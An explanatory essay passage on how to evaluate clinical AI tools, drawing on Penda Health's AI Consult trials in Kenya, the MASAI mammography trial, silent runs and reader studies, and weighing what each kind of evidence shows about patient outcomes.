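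Penda had already changed the tool several times. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice. Penda then made the tool run automatically, at first when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so the tool now responds whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

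Another fault appeared only after launch. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it slowed down and its advice came too late to be useful. Penda's staff discovered this by sitting in on consultations. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Even so, clinicians took little notice of the alerts at first. At the start, 35–40% of visits with clinicians who had the tool ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as among colleagues for whom the alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with everyone else's. The share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it.

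The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. The confidence intervals overlap, and Penda had improved both the software and the coaching, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, a one-hour session at the start would have observed clinicians before their use of the tool was typical. Visits were also longer with AI, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

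### From a changed reading to a changed treatment

A more accurate reading doesn't always change a patient's care. If an AI tool helps a pathologist count nine mitoses in a meningioma instead of six, the tumour is still grade 2. But a change from three to four raises the grade, and doctors may then offer radiotherapy after surgery. Researchers can partly address this problem by scoring the treatment decision instead of the count, but readers in a session don't have to treat anyone according to the decisions they record.

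*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of AI Consult that measured treatment more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the treatment plan when the clinician had used AI (odds ratio 1.71).

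Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI and 79% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it was a fairer test of ordinary conditions than the 2025 study, and perhaps a less favourable one.

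What happens after a reading also depends on the follow-up care a hospital can offer. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI system identified women who had a negative mammogram but a high risk of breast cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The benefit came from the extra scan, so a hospital with no spare MRI capacity could buy the same AI and gain nothing from it.

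### Did patients do better?

Even when earlier trials have shown that a treatment works, it may not help the extra patients whom an AI tool finds, because they may differ from the patients in those trials. Their disease may be milder, or they might have recovered without treatment.

In MASAI, the best available measure of benefit is the number of interval cancers, which are often more aggressive than those found at screening. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, but they did not show that it reduces them. Even so, ecancer reports the 12% as a reduction.

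Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the other 65 would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some may be dangerous cancers that doctors can now treat earlier, and others may be cancers that would never have caused trouble, which it does harm to find. If the women screened with AI have fewer cancers at their next screening, earlier detection is the more likely explanation for the extra cancers. MASAI has not yet shown whether fewer women die.

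In Kenya, AI's effect on patients is less clear than its effect on their notes. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI said eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Penda had answers from only about four in ten patients. Agweyu and colleagues followed up nearly everyone. They counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of the others.

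The two groups saw different proportions of their patients at each clinic. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the difference reverses, to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it almost rules out a large benefit but leaves a modest one possible.

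Together with the 2025 results, this suggests that a large drop in treatment errors can lead to a much smaller drop in treatment failures. AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits in that study. If it also prevented five treatment failures, then about 14 errors were prevented for each patient spared a failed treatment. This is a rough comparison between two studies with different measures, but the ratio is plausible because many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

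The outcomes may be poor measures. Korom and colleagues found that patients given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant at a Penda clinic whose heart defect the clinical officer says she would have missed without the tool. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If she had missed it, the error might have gone unnoticed for more than 14 days. Deaths and hospital admissions are less ambiguous, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

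### Silent runs and small live studies

Before a trial of that size, researchers can run the tool silently, on current patients' data but with its output hidden from clinicians. This tests the first premise, at least for the algorithm, on full cases in their natural proportions. It also shows how often the tool would interrupt clinicians, which a hand-picked set of cases cannot show. At Penda, the first response for at least one part of the visit was red in 45–50% of visits handled by clinicians who could not see the alerts. At that rate, a clinic with 60 visits a day could expect 27 to 30 with a red alert.

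A silent run can't show how clinicians respond, and it raises an ethical problem when the tool is right. Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without access. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain, died after the tool had logged several red alerts that nobody saw. The patient might have died even if a clinician had seen them. In the group with access, an infant with low oxygen levels died although the tool had recommended oxygen, at a time when alerts did not always appear on the screen. Researchers should decide before a silent run whether someone will check for urgent findings. Checking interferes slightly with the comparison, but that seems acceptable.

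The next step is to let a few clinicians use the tool on real patients under close supervision. Soon after Penda launched the first version of AI Consult, its quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. That justified continuing, but zero in 99 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Agweyu and colleagues later had physicians review 1,000 red alerts from the second version, and the physicians judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because red alerts concern the most serious problems, but they show why a small study can catch only common faults. In the later trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping.

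Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting these early live studies, researchers should describe who used the tool and how they were trained, how it fitted into their work, how often they agreed with it, what errors and harms occurred, and what the developers changed during the study. The changes are easy to overlook, but if Penda had reported only the final version of AI Consult, another clinic might have installed it without the coaching and found that staff ignored it.

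### What a session can do that a trial can't

The first reason to use reader studies is safety. If a pathologist in a session trusts the AI and misses a grade 3 tumour, no patient goes without treatment. Researchers can even include AI errors on purpose, which would be unethical if the doctors were treating patients. Matsumoto and colleagues did this with false boxes on chest X-rays.

Readers can also judge the same case with and without AI, whereas a patient in a trial usually gets only one kind of care. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women partly because its two groups contained different women with different cancers. The prostate MRI study by Twilt and colleagues measured a gain in accuracy with scans from 360 men because each scan was read both with and without AI.

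Researchers can also watch a failure as it happens. After the infant's death at Penda, reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts. In the xPath sessions, the researchers could see pathologists relying too much on the boxes and could ask them about it a few minutes later. A trial might have shown that the grades were too low without showing why.

Sessions are also quick, which matters when developers replace their models every few months. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021, and its main result came out in January 2026. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time the results were published. A hospital can't wait for a new trial of every update, but it could ask a dozen clinicians to spend an hour with the new version and see whether they still notice its errors.
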